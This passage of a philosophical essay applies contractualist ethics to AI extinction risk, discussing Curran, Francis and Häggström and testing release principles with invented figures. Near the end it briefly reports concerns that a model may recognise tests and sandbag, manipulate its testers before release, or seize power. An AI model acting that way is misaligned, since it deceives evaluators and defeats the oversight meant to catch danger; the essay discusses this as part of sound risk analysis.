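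Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, objects that this works for the Great Sphinx of Giza but not for human beings, because human beings die. We can preserve the Sphinx without building another, but humanity is more like a forest, which will disappear unless somebody plants new trees. So anyone who wants humanity to last must want more people to be born. Frick could easily accept this. A forester can replace dying trees without covering the whole country with them, and humanity needs only enough births to keep it going. But Frick would still face the hard question of how few people would be enough.

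His view also leaves a contractualist with two kinds of reason that are difficult to compare. Humanity's value isn't a personal reason, so a developer who risked humanity's survival might show contempt for something precious without thereby wronging anyone. Suppose a patient will die unless the developer releases its system now. We can use contractualism to weigh her complaint against another person's, but it includes no method for weighing her complaint against the value of humanity. Finneron-Burns notes that the good of humanity can conflict with the good of individual people, and she is unsure whether the good of humanity could outweigh great suffering among individuals.

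*Do We Owe the Past a Future* (Kaczmarek and Beard 2022) defends a reason to prevent extinction that does involve particular people. It argues that when someone makes a great sacrifice, beyond what duty requires, because she reasonably judges that it will enable others to achieve a greater good, people wrong her if they then fail to promote that good. Finneron-Burns has questioned whether this gives us a duty to prevent extinction. Scanlon includes the dead among those to whom we owe justification, so the proposal fits his theory better than claims made by people who never exist. Even so, it is doubtful that the complaint of a soldier who died in 1944 could outweigh that of a patient who is dying now.

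### Torres on a misaligned superintelligence

Torres separates the process of Going Extinct from the later condition of Being Extinct, much as we separate dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that a superintelligence killing us all would be terrible, but people disagree about whether the absence of humans afterwards also matters.

Equivalence views, as Torres calls them, hold that extinction is only as bad as the process that brings it about. Further-loss views hold that the absence of human beings is an additional loss, while pro-extinctionists hold that it would be an improvement. Torres counts Scanlon's contractualism as an equivalence view, citing Finneron-Burns. Frick's position fits the further-loss description because he thinks humanity itself is worth preserving. Beard and Kaczmarek's position fits it too, though for them the loss is the good lives that particular people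 would have had.

Torres is, with some qualifications, an equivalence theorist, and doubts that a superintelligence is likely to kill us. Torres and Finneron-Burns agree that a voluntary and harmless extinction would be unobjectionable and a violent one dreadful, but they disagree about how the number of victims matters. Torres illustrates equivalence views by assuming that a catastrophe becomes steadily worse as more people die, so that extinction is the worst catastrophe because it has the most victims. A contractualist who respects the individualist restriction can't add up deaths in this way. For her, extinction is worse than a smaller massacre because each victim may suffer added despair from knowing that nobody will survive.

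Many further-loss theorists think the deaths are a small part of what makes extinction bad. Torres quotes the philosopher Peter Singer and two co-authors, who wrote in 2013 that the worst thing about extinction would be "that there would be no future generations". Someone who believes this might accept many deaths now to make extinction slightly less likely. Under Scanlon's test, each person who would die can ask who had a stronger complaint than hers, and that cannot be someone who will never exist.

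Most pro-extinctionists condemn murder as firmly as anyone else. Benatar, for example, accepts a dying-extinction but not a killing-extinction. Contractualists would agree that the killing is wrong, and their personal-reasons restriction excludes the claim that an empty world would be better. But they face a problem of their own if humanity continues and one future person in a thousand has a life worse than nothing. Those people will exist, so they can object to principles that let humanity go on, while the happy people who would never exist if humanity stopped can't object to its stopping.

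If we judge by outcomes, someone in constant agony could have a stronger complaint than a present person who wants a child, and we might have to conclude that people should stop having children. Ex post contractualists can reply that the last generation would suffer terribly too, and that we should try to prevent the agony before we give up on having descendants. The problem is much easier if we judge by prospects. Someone born in 2100 would have a 999 in 1,000 chance of a life worth living, so her prospects give her little to complain about unless we could make the bad outcome less likely.

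Philosophers also disagree about what would count as human extinction. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Torres points out that, on this definition, a superintelligence could kill every member of our species without ending humanity, because it would itself count as humanity. Frick's list of valuable capacities raises a similar question, since an artificial mind might one day reason morally and produce art. Finneron-Burns insists that humanity requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. Drawing on Bernard Williams, she suggests that it may matter to us that our own species does these things, even if it makes no difference to the universe. The people whom the system kills would have the same complaint whether or not the machine that replaces them counts as humanity.

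### One year, fifty years or two hundred years

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a company releases an AI system that may kill everyone after one, fifty or two hundred years. The date of the catastrophe determines who would have been born in time to die in it.

| When the system kills everyone | Who dies | Which victims were later-born | Who never exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, one year after release | Nearly everyone who was alive at the release, and the babies born since | Only babies under a year old | Everyone whose birth would have come after the catastrophe, including all those due in 2050 |
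| 2076, fifty years after release | The survivors among those alive at the release, and everybody younger | Everyone under 50 | Everyone whose birth would have come after 2076 |
| 2226, two hundred years after release | Everyone alive in 2226 | All of them | Everyone whose birth would have come after 2226 |

If nobody has a claim to be born, people born later have a complaint about being killed only if the catastrophe happens during their lifetimes. A woman due to be born in 2050 has this complaint if the system causes a catastrophe in 2076, when she would be 26, but not if it causes one in 2027, although that would deprive her of her whole life.

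An early catastrophe changes who has the gravest complaint but does not remove it, so a developer is not rewarded for a system that kills people quickly. At each of the three dates, there are newborn babies who would lose about eighty years of life. In 2027, most of the children who would lose nearly a whole life were alive at the release, whereas in 2076 and 2226 all of them were born after it. Under the individualist restriction, the strongest complaint is therefore about equally strong in every row.

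The date of the deaths affects how open that complaint is to objection. The non-identity problem hardly arises for people killed in 2027, but anyone who wants to condemn the release on behalf of people killed in 2226 needs Kumar's argument or another answer to that problem.

A developer will not usually know in advance when a catastrophe would happen. There might be a 1 in 100 chance of one in 2027 and, if humanity survives that, another 1 in 100 chance in 2076, with engineers able to remove only one of these risks before release. Someone born in 2050 will exist only if the first catastrophe does not happen. Removing the first risk would make it more likely that someone in her position exists, but it would not lower the risk she faces once she does. Removing the second would spare her a 1 in 100 chance of losing about two-thirds of her life, which is worth roughly 0.07 units on the ten-point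 scale.

On Beard and Kaczmarek's view, she could have some complaint about the first danger, but with *k* at 0.2 it would be worth 0.02, much less than her complaint about the second. On Finneron-Burns's view it is worth nothing, so the case for removing the first danger has to come from people who are already alive or will be by 2027. Their case is strong, because an infant in 2026 faces a 1 in 100 chance of losing almost her entire life, which gives her a complaint worth about 0.1.

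## Ten patients or AI safety research: small reductions in a shared risk

Every infant alive would have a serious complaint if an engineer could remove a 1 in 100 chance of extinction and didn't. Few people have that much influence. A donor to AI safety research may lower the chance of a catastrophe by less than one in a million, and the same money might save someone who is dying now.

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay to treat ten patients or fund AI security research to protect a country of 100 million people. The patients will certainly die without the treatment and will almost certainly live with it. The country's people face a one in a million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all within their lifetimes, and Arthur's donation would halve that risk to five in ten million. Since 100 million × 0.0000005 = 50, the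 research saves 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment.

Curran argues against longtermism, the view that we should often do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the very far future. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill conservatively estimate that we should expect at least 100 trillion future people, and they consider a quadrillion a more reasonable estimate. With that many people, a tiny improvement in each person's prospects adds up to an enormous expected benefit. Greaves and MacAskill also claim that longtermism is compatible with many moral theories, including plausible ones that don't simply tell us to bring about the best outcome. Curran disputes that claim, as does Heikkinen (2022) in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*.

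Curran accepts that the research does more good in expectation. But she denies that Arthur may add up 100 million tiny complaints and weigh the total against the patients' complaints.

### Four ways to compare the complaints

Partial aggregationists add up smaller complaints against a larger one only if each is relevant, meaning close enough to the larger one in strength. Ten people facing quadriplegia might together outweigh one person facing death, but no number of football viewers could outweigh Jones in the transmitter room. Contractualists who keep the individualist restriction reject even partial aggregation.

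Curran combines each of these positions with the ex ante and ex post views. The table gives her verdicts on the original case and on a variant in which each inhabitant faces an independent risk of the same size.

| View | Shared risk | Independent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, no aggregation | Treat the ten | Treat the ten |
| Ex ante, partial aggregation | Treat the ten | Treat the ten |
| Ex post, no aggregation | Treat the ten | Fund the research |
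| Ex post, partial aggregation | Treat the ten | Fund the research |

If we judge by prospects and don't aggregate, the patients clearly have the stronger complaints. The treatment takes each patient from certain death to almost certain survival, while the research improves each inhabitant's chance of survival by five in ten million. If death would be equally bad for all of them, each patient's complaint is about two million times as strong as any inhabitant's.

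Someone who allows partial aggregation must first decide whether the inhabitants' complaints are relevant. Alex Voorhoeve explains relevance by how much concern people may show for themselves. You may let a stranger die to save your own life, but not to avoid a sore throat. A person with so little at stake shouldn't press her claim when someone else could die as a result, so her claim is irrelevant, however many people have similar ones. Curran turns this into the sacrifice test: a complaint about suffering x is relevant to a complaint about suffering y only if you may let someone else suffer y to avoid x yourself.

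Curran applies the test to a case called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road, and nobody else is nearby to help. The road is fairly dangerous and he can't see far along it, so crossing carries a very small risk that a vehicle will kill him. She expects most people to agree that he must cross anyway. She concludes that when someone else faces near-certain death, a complaint about a tiny risk of death is as irrelevant as a complaint about a headache. She allows that some people may judge differently if Harry has to enter a low-risk death lottery to save the child, but she trusts judgments about everyday cases more.

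But Harry's case has only one rescuer. Suppose that saving the child required each of 100 million people to accept a separate risk of death of five in ten million. None of them could refuse under the sacrifice test, yet about 50 of them would die to save her. This differs from a million people putting up with headaches to save a life, where nobody suffers anything worse than a headache. The test therefore gives good reason to ignore small risks only if we already judge by prospects, or if the risk is shared and probably nobody will die.

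### No outcome with fifty deaths

An ex post contractualist might seem to have an easy argument for funding the research. If Arthur treats the ten patients, 100 inhabitants will die. If he funds the research, the patients and 50 inhabitants will die, which is 40 fewer deaths in all.

This reasoning is roughly right if the risks are independent. We can check it with the ranking method that Steuwer describes. If Arthur treats the patients, there is about a 98 per cent chance that at least 80 people will die. If he funds the research, the chance is below 1 per cent. Whoever turns out to be the eightieth worst-off person therefore has an almost undiscounted complaint of death against treating the patients. The complaints on the two sides are now about equally strong, so the tie-breaking argument from the lifeguard's case lets even a contractualist who refuses to aggregate save the greater number.

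Arthur's actual case is different because the inhabitants share one risk. Either the catastrophe happens and kills 100 million people, or it doesn't happen and nobody dies. No possible outcome kills just 50 or 100 inhabitants, so there are no 50 people whom Arthur can expect to save. Curran argues that there are instead 100 million complaints of death, each discounted by how unlikely the donation is to make the difference. The chance that it will is five in ten million, so we discount each complaint by 99.99995 per cent. The patients' complaints need hardly any discount, so they are stronger if we compare complaints one at a time.

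The inhabitants' discounted complaints would still add up to 50 complaints of death, but Curran thinks a partial aggregationist isn't allowed to add them. If the risks were independent, Arthur could tell the patients that treating them would mean leaving about 50 other people to die. With a shared risk he can't honestly say this, because he is almost certain that nobody else would die if he treated them. Harry's case is a closer match here too, since nobody may let ten people die to avoid a five in ten million risk of being killed in a disaster.

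The dispute between ex ante and ex post contractualists matters much less for a shared risk than it did for the vaccines. As with the gas over California, an ex ante contractualist and an ex post contractualist who discounts will agree on each inhabitant's complaint. An ex post contractualist who counts every possible death in full must accept the strange conclusion that halving the risk makes no difference, because everyone in the country might die whichever option Arthur chooses.

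The result conflicts with Steuwer's principle that we should treat equal statistical losses alike. Curran replies that expected numbers matter only as a guide to what we expect to happen and how we can justify our choices to people. Fifty expected deaths usually mean that about 50 people will die, but in Arthur's case almost certainly nobody will. This explains why Arthur has less to tell the patients. It is less clear why the inhabitants should accept the difference, because each faces the same danger either way.

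### The city under the volcano

The same reasoning seems to rule out government protection against rare disasters. Curran raises this objection herself in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). In her example, a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a nearby city. An expensive engineering project would remove the risk. Elsewhere, a patient called Donald will die without an expensive treatment, and the government can't afford both.

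The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation. But each resident can complain only of a 1 in 2,000 chance of death, while Donald will certainly die without help, so a contractualist has to save Donald. Curran admits that this is hard to accept, because it seems sensible, and perhaps obligatory, for a government to protect the city.

She suggests we can judge a whole programme of disaster prevention instead of a single project. Any one project will probably save nobody, but a large enough programme will almost certainly save someone. Suppose a government protects many cities from independent risks of 0.05 per cent each. With 2,000 cities, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one project prevents a disaster, and with about 9,200 the chance reaches 99 per cent. The people the programme saves would then have almost undiscounted ex post complaints against abandoning it. Curran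 thinks this defence doesn't work for efforts to prevent global catastrophes, because each changes the probability so little that we would need an impractical number of them. If each changed it by five in ten million, we would need more than nine million projects to reach 99 per cent.

Curran identifies two weaknesses in this reply. The first is that a programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives seems well worth having, but a complaint of death discounted by 30 per cent is still weaker than Donald's. She suggests that contractualists might accept this limit, or adopt partial aggregation so that they can add up the discounted complaints, which are surely close enough in strength to his. The second is that a useless project can be justified by combining it with a good one. If a programme will save thousands of lives, we can add a worthless project that deprives one patient of his treatment,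 and the enlarged programme will still have the strongest complaints in its favour.

If the patient can reject the enlarged programme because the government could run the same programme without the worthless project, other patients could reject the useful projects on similar grounds. Removing any one of 9,200 projects lowers the programme's chance of success by a tiny amount, so the patient whose treatment it displaced could insist on removing it. If enough patients did this, little of the programme would remain. Curran notes that ex post contractualists may judge a group of actions differently from the actions within it. They need that to be true here, although critics usually treat it as a flaw in their view.

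Her other reply is that the probabilities are low for different reasons. We know how to build houses that withstand earthquakes, and the main uncertainty is whether an earthquake will come. Over a long enough period one probably will, so the chance that the building work saves someone keeps rising. Curran thinks that we can't reliably control what happens in the far future, and that considering a longer period doesn't make our efforts more likely to succeed.

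The period may have to be very long. If the volcano's annual risk is 0.05 per cent, the chance of an eruption is about 5 per cent over a century and reaches 63 per cent after about 2,000 years. Donald would then lose his treatment mainly because of complaints from people living in the city many centuries after his death. Curran herself calls it peculiar that contractualists could favour some long-term projects in this way.

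The reply also fits Arthur's case badly. His research is very effective, since it halves the risk of an AI catastrophe. It changes the probability by only five in ten million because the catastrophe was so unlikely, just as the engineering project achieves little in expectation for each resident because eruptions are rare. Curran's contrast works for research that we have little reason to think will succeed, but that isn't the research she described. Both replies also rely on judging by outcomes, so an ex ante contractualist still has to save Donald.

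### Francis on small risks of death

Kacper Kowalczyk also suggested to Curran that perhaps we should decide which complaints are relevant before we discount them. The inhabitants' complaints would then count, because they are about death, as the patients' are. After discounting, they would add up to 50, against the patients' ten.

Curran objects with an example. A new flight path would greatly shorten many journeys, but it would pass over a remote island with one inhabitant, who would face a tiny risk of a plane falling on him. If we compared the undiscounted complaints first, the passengers' convenience could not count against his death, and the flights would be wrong however small the risk. That would make partial aggregation far too cautious.

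*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) offers a way around this. In its main case, eight million New Yorkers face a 1 in 10,000 chance of all being killed, and 100 Texans face certain death. We can either remove the risk to the New Yorkers or save the Texans. Francis thinks we should protect the New Yorkers, which saves 800 lives in expectation.

The argument starts with a lottery that will randomly select 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die. We can save those 800, whoever they are, or one Californian, Ted. Hardly anyone would choose Ted. Francis infers that each New Yorker's 1 in 10,000 risk must be relevant to Ted's certain death. Francis then assumes that the strength and relevance of one person's claim can't depend on how many others have similar claims, or on whether we can satisfy those claims together. So a New Yorker's claim stays relevant if she is the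 only person in the lottery, and also if a single draw decides whether all eight million live or die. In the single-draw case the risk is shared, as it is in Arthur's case, so by the same reasoning Arthur should fund the research.

An ex post contractualist can resist this by saying that we save the 800 because we know 800 people will die, whereas with a shared risk we don't know that anybody will. Francis replies that this ignores the claims of the actual people involved. Suppose 99 million people each hold one of 100 million lottery tickets, one of which will kill its holder. We can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. If only one person held a ticket, his risk would be too small to rule out preventing the broken fingers. We may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital, even though car journeys in the United States cause roughly one fatal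 injury in every ten million trips. With 99 million ticket-holders, somebody will almost certainly die, but each has the same claim as the single ticket-holder had. Francis argues that if only individuals have claims, nobody's claim is strong enough to make the broken fingers irrelevant.

Francis reconciles these verdicts by separating several things we might mean by a claim's strength. Whether a claim stays relevant depends on how bad the harm would be if it happened. Whether it makes other claims irrelevant, and how much it adds to the total, depends on the expected loss. A small risk of death can therefore count against certain death without excluding a broken finger. This also answers Curran's objection about the island. The islander's risk counts, but it is too small to stop us from also counting the passengers' convenience.

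Francis accepts that, on this view, we should sometimes prevent a very large number of migraines rather than the death of one randomly chosen Californian. Joe Horton thinks any theory with that implication is inadequate, particularly if it also implies that we should save a known person from death rather than prevent any number of migraines. Francis replies that we already accept such trade-offs. On a rough estimate from the industry's share of the world economy, air pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems kills between 100 and 330 people a year. It is far from obvious that we should stop making them, though we would be much more inclined to stop if the manufacturing were sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy.

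The individualist principle Francis appeals to is weaker than Scanlon's, because it allows us to add claims together once we have assessed them one by one. A contractualist who keeps Scanlon's stronger principle has to treat the ten patients even if Francis is right about which claims are relevant.

### From donors to developers

Curran limits her argument to reasons of beneficence, which concern whom we should help. A company that releases a dangerous AI system creates the danger itself, rather than choosing between two groups who need its money. The people who object to a delay may also have less to lose than a dying patient.

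The size of the change in probability matters most. Curran's argument depends on a donation barely changing anyone's chance of survival, and she accepts that it doesn't apply to actions that affect the future more reliably, such as leaving money in trust. A donor may not know whether the research will work, but a company that doesn't release a system can be sure that this system's release won't kill anyone. If the release would have put people at substantial risk, each of them has a substantial complaint, whether we judge by prospects or discount ex post. If crossing the road gave Harry a 1 in 10 chance of death, many people would let him stay where he was, and by the sacrifice test such a risk could be relevant to the child's death. We can't tell from the test where the line falls between 1 in 10 and five in ten million.

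Scanlon tests principles for everyone to follow, so a principle that permits one company to release its system also permits its rivals to release theirs. People can therefore complain about the whole risk they would face if developers were free to act on that principle. They can do so even if a company answers that a rival will release a similar system next month, so holding its own back would reduce the danger about as little as Arthur's donation does. We can use this reasoning to decide which principle to accept, but if rivals ignore the principle, one company's restraint will do little for the people it was supposed to protect.

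The same reasoning should apply to donors as to developers. Suppose the country's risk is 1 in 10, each donation lowers it by five in ten million, and these reductions add up. Then 200,000 donations would remove the risk entirely. They would save ten million people in expectation, but two million patients would go untreated. A strict contractualist would still treat the patients, since each of them would lose ten times as much as an inhabitant would in expectation. A partial aggregationist could well choose the donations instead. Curran considers the objection that real risks may be much higher than one in a million, and replies that we still can't control the far future with any confidence. This reply is more convincing about one donation than about all of them together.

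The competing complaints matter too, but they have to be weighed together with the size of the risk. Arthur has to disappoint people who will die. The airline would disappoint only passengers who want a shorter journey, but it may fly over the island because the risk is tiny. If the flights gave the islander a 1 in 100 chance of death, no passenger could reasonably insist on them to save an hour. A company that would lose only income by waiting is like the airline, so it may go ahead only if the risk is very small. If patients will die because the company waits, they have complaints like those of Arthur's ten patients.

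Curran sets the non-identity problem aside and assumes that future people's complaints count in the same way as ours. Her case against longtermism would be stronger without these two assumptions, because both favour future people. Floris (2026) argues that people in the distant future have less stringent rights than present people, other things being equal. His argument makes little difference to a danger that could arrive within a few decades, because many of the people it threatens are already alive. The 100 million people in Arthur's case are also alive, although Curran uses them to represent future generations.

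It is harder to say how much it matters that a developer creates the risk. Suppose Arthur's hospital can treat the ten patients only by running an AI system that raises the country's risk from five in ten million to one in a million. Everyone's prospects are the same as in the original case, but Arthur would now be adding to the danger instead of failing to reduce it. A contractualist who looks only at what each person stands to gain or lose must reach the same verdict in both cases, and that seems right for a risk this small. If we may endanger an islander slightly to shorten some flights, we may presumably endanger people slightly to save ten lives.

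With larger risks, we judge imposing a risk more harshly than failing to prevent one. Suppose an ambulance driver can save a dying child only by taking a route that has a 1 in 10 chance of killing a pedestrian. Now suppose the pedestrian is instead sitting under a tree that has a 1 in 10 chance of falling and killing her, and the driver has time to warn her or to save the child, but not both. He should save the child. Yet few people would let him take the dangerous route in the first case, although each person's prospects are the same in both cases and the child has ten times as much to lose.

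Contractualists can explain this without appealing to the value of outcomes. People have reason to want control over what happens to their bodies, and they would lose much of it under a principle that let others put them in serious danger whenever somebody else had more to gain. A principle that lets the driver leave the pedestrian under the tree doesn't take that control away. A strict rule against endangering people is also much easier to follow than a strict rule that requires us to remove every danger, because we can all refrain from endangering one another at the same time, but nobody can rescue everyone.

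This gives the people a developer would endanger a complaint that the inhabitants in Arthur's case lack. The complaint matters most when the developer defends the release by pointing to patients who will otherwise die, because comparing prospects alone might favor those patients. But a developer who releases a system to save them is more like the driver on the dangerous route than a donor who funds their treatment. The pedestrian's case suggests that a 1 in 10 risk is too much to impose even to save a life, and the islander's suggests that a tiny risk is acceptable even for convenience. Neither case shows how large a risk the developer may impose to save the patients.

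## Releasing a frontier AI model: which principle could be justified to everyone

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares releasing a frontier AI model, one of the most capable in existence, to a gamble in a taxi. You are riding with the two people dearest to you when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. If you have 40 years left to live, a 1 per cent chance of death means an expected loss of 146 days of life. Saving five minutes would be worth the risk only if the chance of a crash were below about 1 in 4 million.

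Häggström, writing just before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, notes that nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new model, that far more is at stake on both sides than in the taxi case, and that the taxi driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all of this strengthens the company's duty to hold back. A contractualist can't accept every part of that, because under the individualist restriction no victim has a stronger complaint when eight billion people die than when four do. But she can add that everyone in the taxi saves the same five minutes, whereas a new model endangers many people who will gain very little from it.

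The Manhattan Project faced a similar choice before its first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945. Its physicists thought it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, but some uncertainty remained. Three of them studied the question more closely and reached the same conclusion, but they ended their 1946 report by calling further work "highly desirable", since the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment. Nobody who approved the test can have read that sentence, though the doubt behind it was presumably older. Häggström finds a similar passage in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI thought the model probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources on its own, called for further research on such risks, and released it.

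Häggström would accept a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of extinction, because he thinks he runs a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street. To describe when a risk becomes too great, he uses the term "Faust parameter", which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. Your Faust parameter is the highest probability of extinction from continued AI development that you would accept. Aaronson set his own at 2 per cent, arguing that many other things threaten humanity and that AI might save us from them. Aaronson was then spending a year at OpenAI as a visiting scientist, working on the theory of AI safety (interview in Filan 2023). Häggström gives no figure for himself, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

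### Consent, and what developers have said

Häggström doubts that informed consent, which lets a patient refuse surgery, can extend to a technology that affects everybody. If each person could refuse, a single refusal would stop a project, so hardly any large project could go ahead. Hansson argues that a process without a right to opt out shouldn't be called informed consent. Häggström asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

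Reasonable rejection doesn't give anyone a veto just for objecting. Someone who objects to all new software can't stop it unless their complaint is stronger than those of the people who want it. Millions of enthusiasts also can't waive a stranger's complaint by agreeing among themselves.

Häggström cites public statements by the heads of two leading AI companies to show that the companies know about the danger. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent. Amodei was talking about advanced AI in general, not a single model, but if his range is a chance of death, someone with 40 years left would lose 4 to 10 years of expected life.

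In January 2026, according to Semafor, Amodei wrote in an essay that disaster was plausible though not inevitable, and that an AI system might itself seize power. Quartz quotes the same essay as saying that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", which omits that companies like his are building it. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello. He has also called for compulsory testing and auditing of frontier models, as with airplanes, and for powers to block or reverse an unsafe release. A developer who says these things has warned the public and invited regulation, but this doesn't mean anyone has agreed to bear the risk.

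### Three principles and three people

Principle A lets a developer release a model whenever its own estimate of the extinction risk is below a limit that it chose.

Principle B lets a developer release a model only if this improves the prospects of people in every standpoint.

Principle C forbids anyone to develop superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. It comes from the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. When the Future of Life Institute announced the statement, it complained that companies were pursuing the technology without "broad public consent".

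We can test these principles with invented figures. Suppose a company releases a model in 2026 that may kill everyone in 2056. Two women are 20 at the release, and only one of them uses the model. A third woman is born in 2050. All three would otherwise live to 90, so the catastrophe would take 40 years of life from each of the first two and 84 from the third. The table gives each woman's gain from the model, expressed as the number of days of healthy life she would value equally, and her expected loss at three levels of risk. It ignores the small chance that a catastrophe cuts the gains short.

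| Standpoint | Gain from the model | Loss at 1 in a million | Loss at 0.1 per cent | Loss at 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 365 days | 21 minutes | 15 days | 292 days |
| Non-user | 30 days | 21 minutes | 15 days | 292 days |
| Born in 2050 | 200 days | 44 minutes | 31 days | 614 days |

At a 0.1 per cent risk, all three women have better prospects with the model than without it. At 2 per cent, the user still gains 73 days on balance, but the non-user loses 262 and the woman born in 2050 loses 414. If we may measure the latter's complaint from her own standpoint, as Kumar proposes, hers is the strongest.

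### When prospects and outcomes give the same answer

If we consider only people alive at the release, and assume that they all gain as much as the user, each gains 365 days. A 2 per cent risk of losing 40 years is an expected loss of 292 days, so each person can expect a net gain of 73 days, and an ex ante contractualist permits the release. An ex post contractualist who discounts unlikely harms starts with the outcome in which everyone dies, and multiplies each victim's loss of 40 years by the same 2 per cent to get 292 days. That is less than the 365 days each person would lose under a ban, so this contractualist also permits the release. Both would forbid it if the gain were below 292 days.

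Ex ante and ex post contractualists agree here because the risk is shared, so either everyone dies or no one does. If the same 2 per cent risk struck each person independently, about 160 million people would die, and an ex post contractualist would hardly discount their complaints.

Ex ante and ex post contractualists can disagree when some people gain more than others. An ex ante contractualist compares the non-user's net loss of 262 days from the release with the user's net loss of 73 days from a ban, and forbids the release. An ex post contractualist who takes each outcome separately compares the victims' 292 days with the user's 365, and permits it, because she does not subtract the user's own risk from the user's gain. Both forbid it once we include the woman born in 2050, who has a discounted complaint of 614 days.

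The disagreement can reverse when some people gain from the release without being in danger. Suppose an 80-year-old investor will die before 2056 and his profits are worth 500 days to him. An ex ante contractualist subtracts the later-born woman's gain from her loss, which leaves her with a complaint of 414 days. The investor's complaint is stronger, so the ex ante contractualist permits the release. An ex post contractualist keeps her complaint at 614 days and forbids it. If she gained nothing from the model, there would be nothing to subtract and the two would agree again.

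Undiscounted ex post contractualism forbids the release at every level of risk in the table, because somebody loses 84 years in one possible outcome and nobody gains nearly that much. It would still forbid the release if the risk were 1 in 10³⁰, and similar reasoning would forbid crossing the street in Häggström's example.

Endörfer allows that ex post contractualists might discount a harm that is not foreseeable, but his two tests of foreseeability conflict here. The deaths meet his numerical test, because each person's 2 per cent risk is far above one in eight billion, but they fail his test of near certainty, because there is a 98 per cent chance that nobody dies. He would do better to rely on near certainty, because under the numerical test he would have to count every death in full even if the shared risk were only one in eight billion.

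### A limit that the developer chooses

Under Principle A, a company may apply Aaronson's 2 per cent to its new model. The user could accept this, and so could the company's staff if they expect to gain as much as she does. The staff may sincerely think they are asking others to take only a risk that they take themselves. The non-user and the woman born in 2050 can still reject the principle, because they face at least the same danger for a much smaller gain.

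A company could instead limit the risk of extinction to one in a million. With eight billion people alive, Häggström calculates that this means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls a great many for a single product. He doesn't conclude that this alone makes the release wrong, because decision theorists disagree about how to multiply very small probabilities by very large losses. Including Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future people would raise the figure to ten billion, but Häggström considers that an impractical digression when AI threatens people who are alive now.

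A contractualist compares individual complaints rather than these two totals. The non-user can object to losing 21 minutes, and the woman born in 2050 can object to losing 44. Suppose a model's only benefit is to save each user an hour. Under a ban, the user would lose 60 − 21 = 39 minutes on balance, so the woman born in 2050 has a slightly stronger complaint and can reject the release. If the model saves each user two hours, the user's complaint rises to 99 minutes and the release becomes permissible. Many people would be appalled that a company may take a one in a million chance of ending humanity to save each customer two hours. A contractualist who shares that reaction has to explain it with reasons from outside the theory, such as Frick's claim that humanity is valuable for its own sake.

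But Principle A doesn't require a low limit. It lets the company choose the limit and decide whether it has met it. Kumar thinks that anyone assessing a risk must be able to know about it, including people who want to judge whether imposing it is permissible. A company's private estimate fails this condition if outsiders can't check how the company reached it.

The company may not be able to produce a figure. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, under which OpenAI tested models for dangerous abilities in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI rated each area from low to critical and took the highest as the model's overall rating. Such a rating can give a company reason to take more care, but it is not a probability of extinction that anyone could compare with 2 per cent.

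He also doubts that the tests can show a model to be safe. Testers can try only some of the situations a model will meet after release, and people kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months. A model that recognises a test may perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In its 2025 update, OpenAI listed sandbagging among the abilities it did not yet test for. Testers must also run the model inside the company before its release, and if it is dangerously good at manipulating people, it may manipulate them first.

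A small chance that a company's tests missed a serious fault can matter more than its risk estimate. Suppose the company puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the tests missed a fault that would raise it to 10 per cent. The overall risk is then about 0.1 per cent, a thousand times the estimate, and the non-user's expected loss rises from 21 minutes to 15 days. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. That seems right even if they are honest, because they profit from a low estimate and most of the people in danger cannot examine it.

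### Requiring everybody to gain

Principle B would not let a company trade the non-user's safety for the user's convenience. The non-user sets the limit in the table because she could accept the least risk. With 40 years left, she could accept a risk of up to about 0.2 per cent for a 30-day gain. The woman born in 2050 could accept about 0.65 per cent, and the user 2.5 per cent. A company could raise the non-user's limit by making the model more useful to people who will never buy it, but not by finding more customers.

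Taken literally, though, Principle B gives a veto to anyone who gains nothing. Jeb, the Amish farmer under the flight path, has no use for an AI model, so even a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of death would worsen his prospects and B would forbid the release. B would also forbid every flight over him. Ex ante contractualism allows a small loss to one person when every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Principle B is therefore stricter than the theory that inspired it, and the user can reasonably reject it, since giving up 365 days is a much heavier burden than Jeb's expected loss of 21 minutes.

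In other cases the principle demands too little. Suppose the model carries a 0.1 per cent risk, and another year of testing would lower it to 0.01 per cent. Everyone in the table gains from an immediate release, so B permits it. Waiting would add about 28 days to the expected life of the woman born in 2050. The lower risk would also add 13 days to the user's, but if a year without the model takes away 20, she would lose 7 days on balance. The later-born woman's complaint against releasing now is four times as strong as the user's complaint against waiting, so the company should wait.

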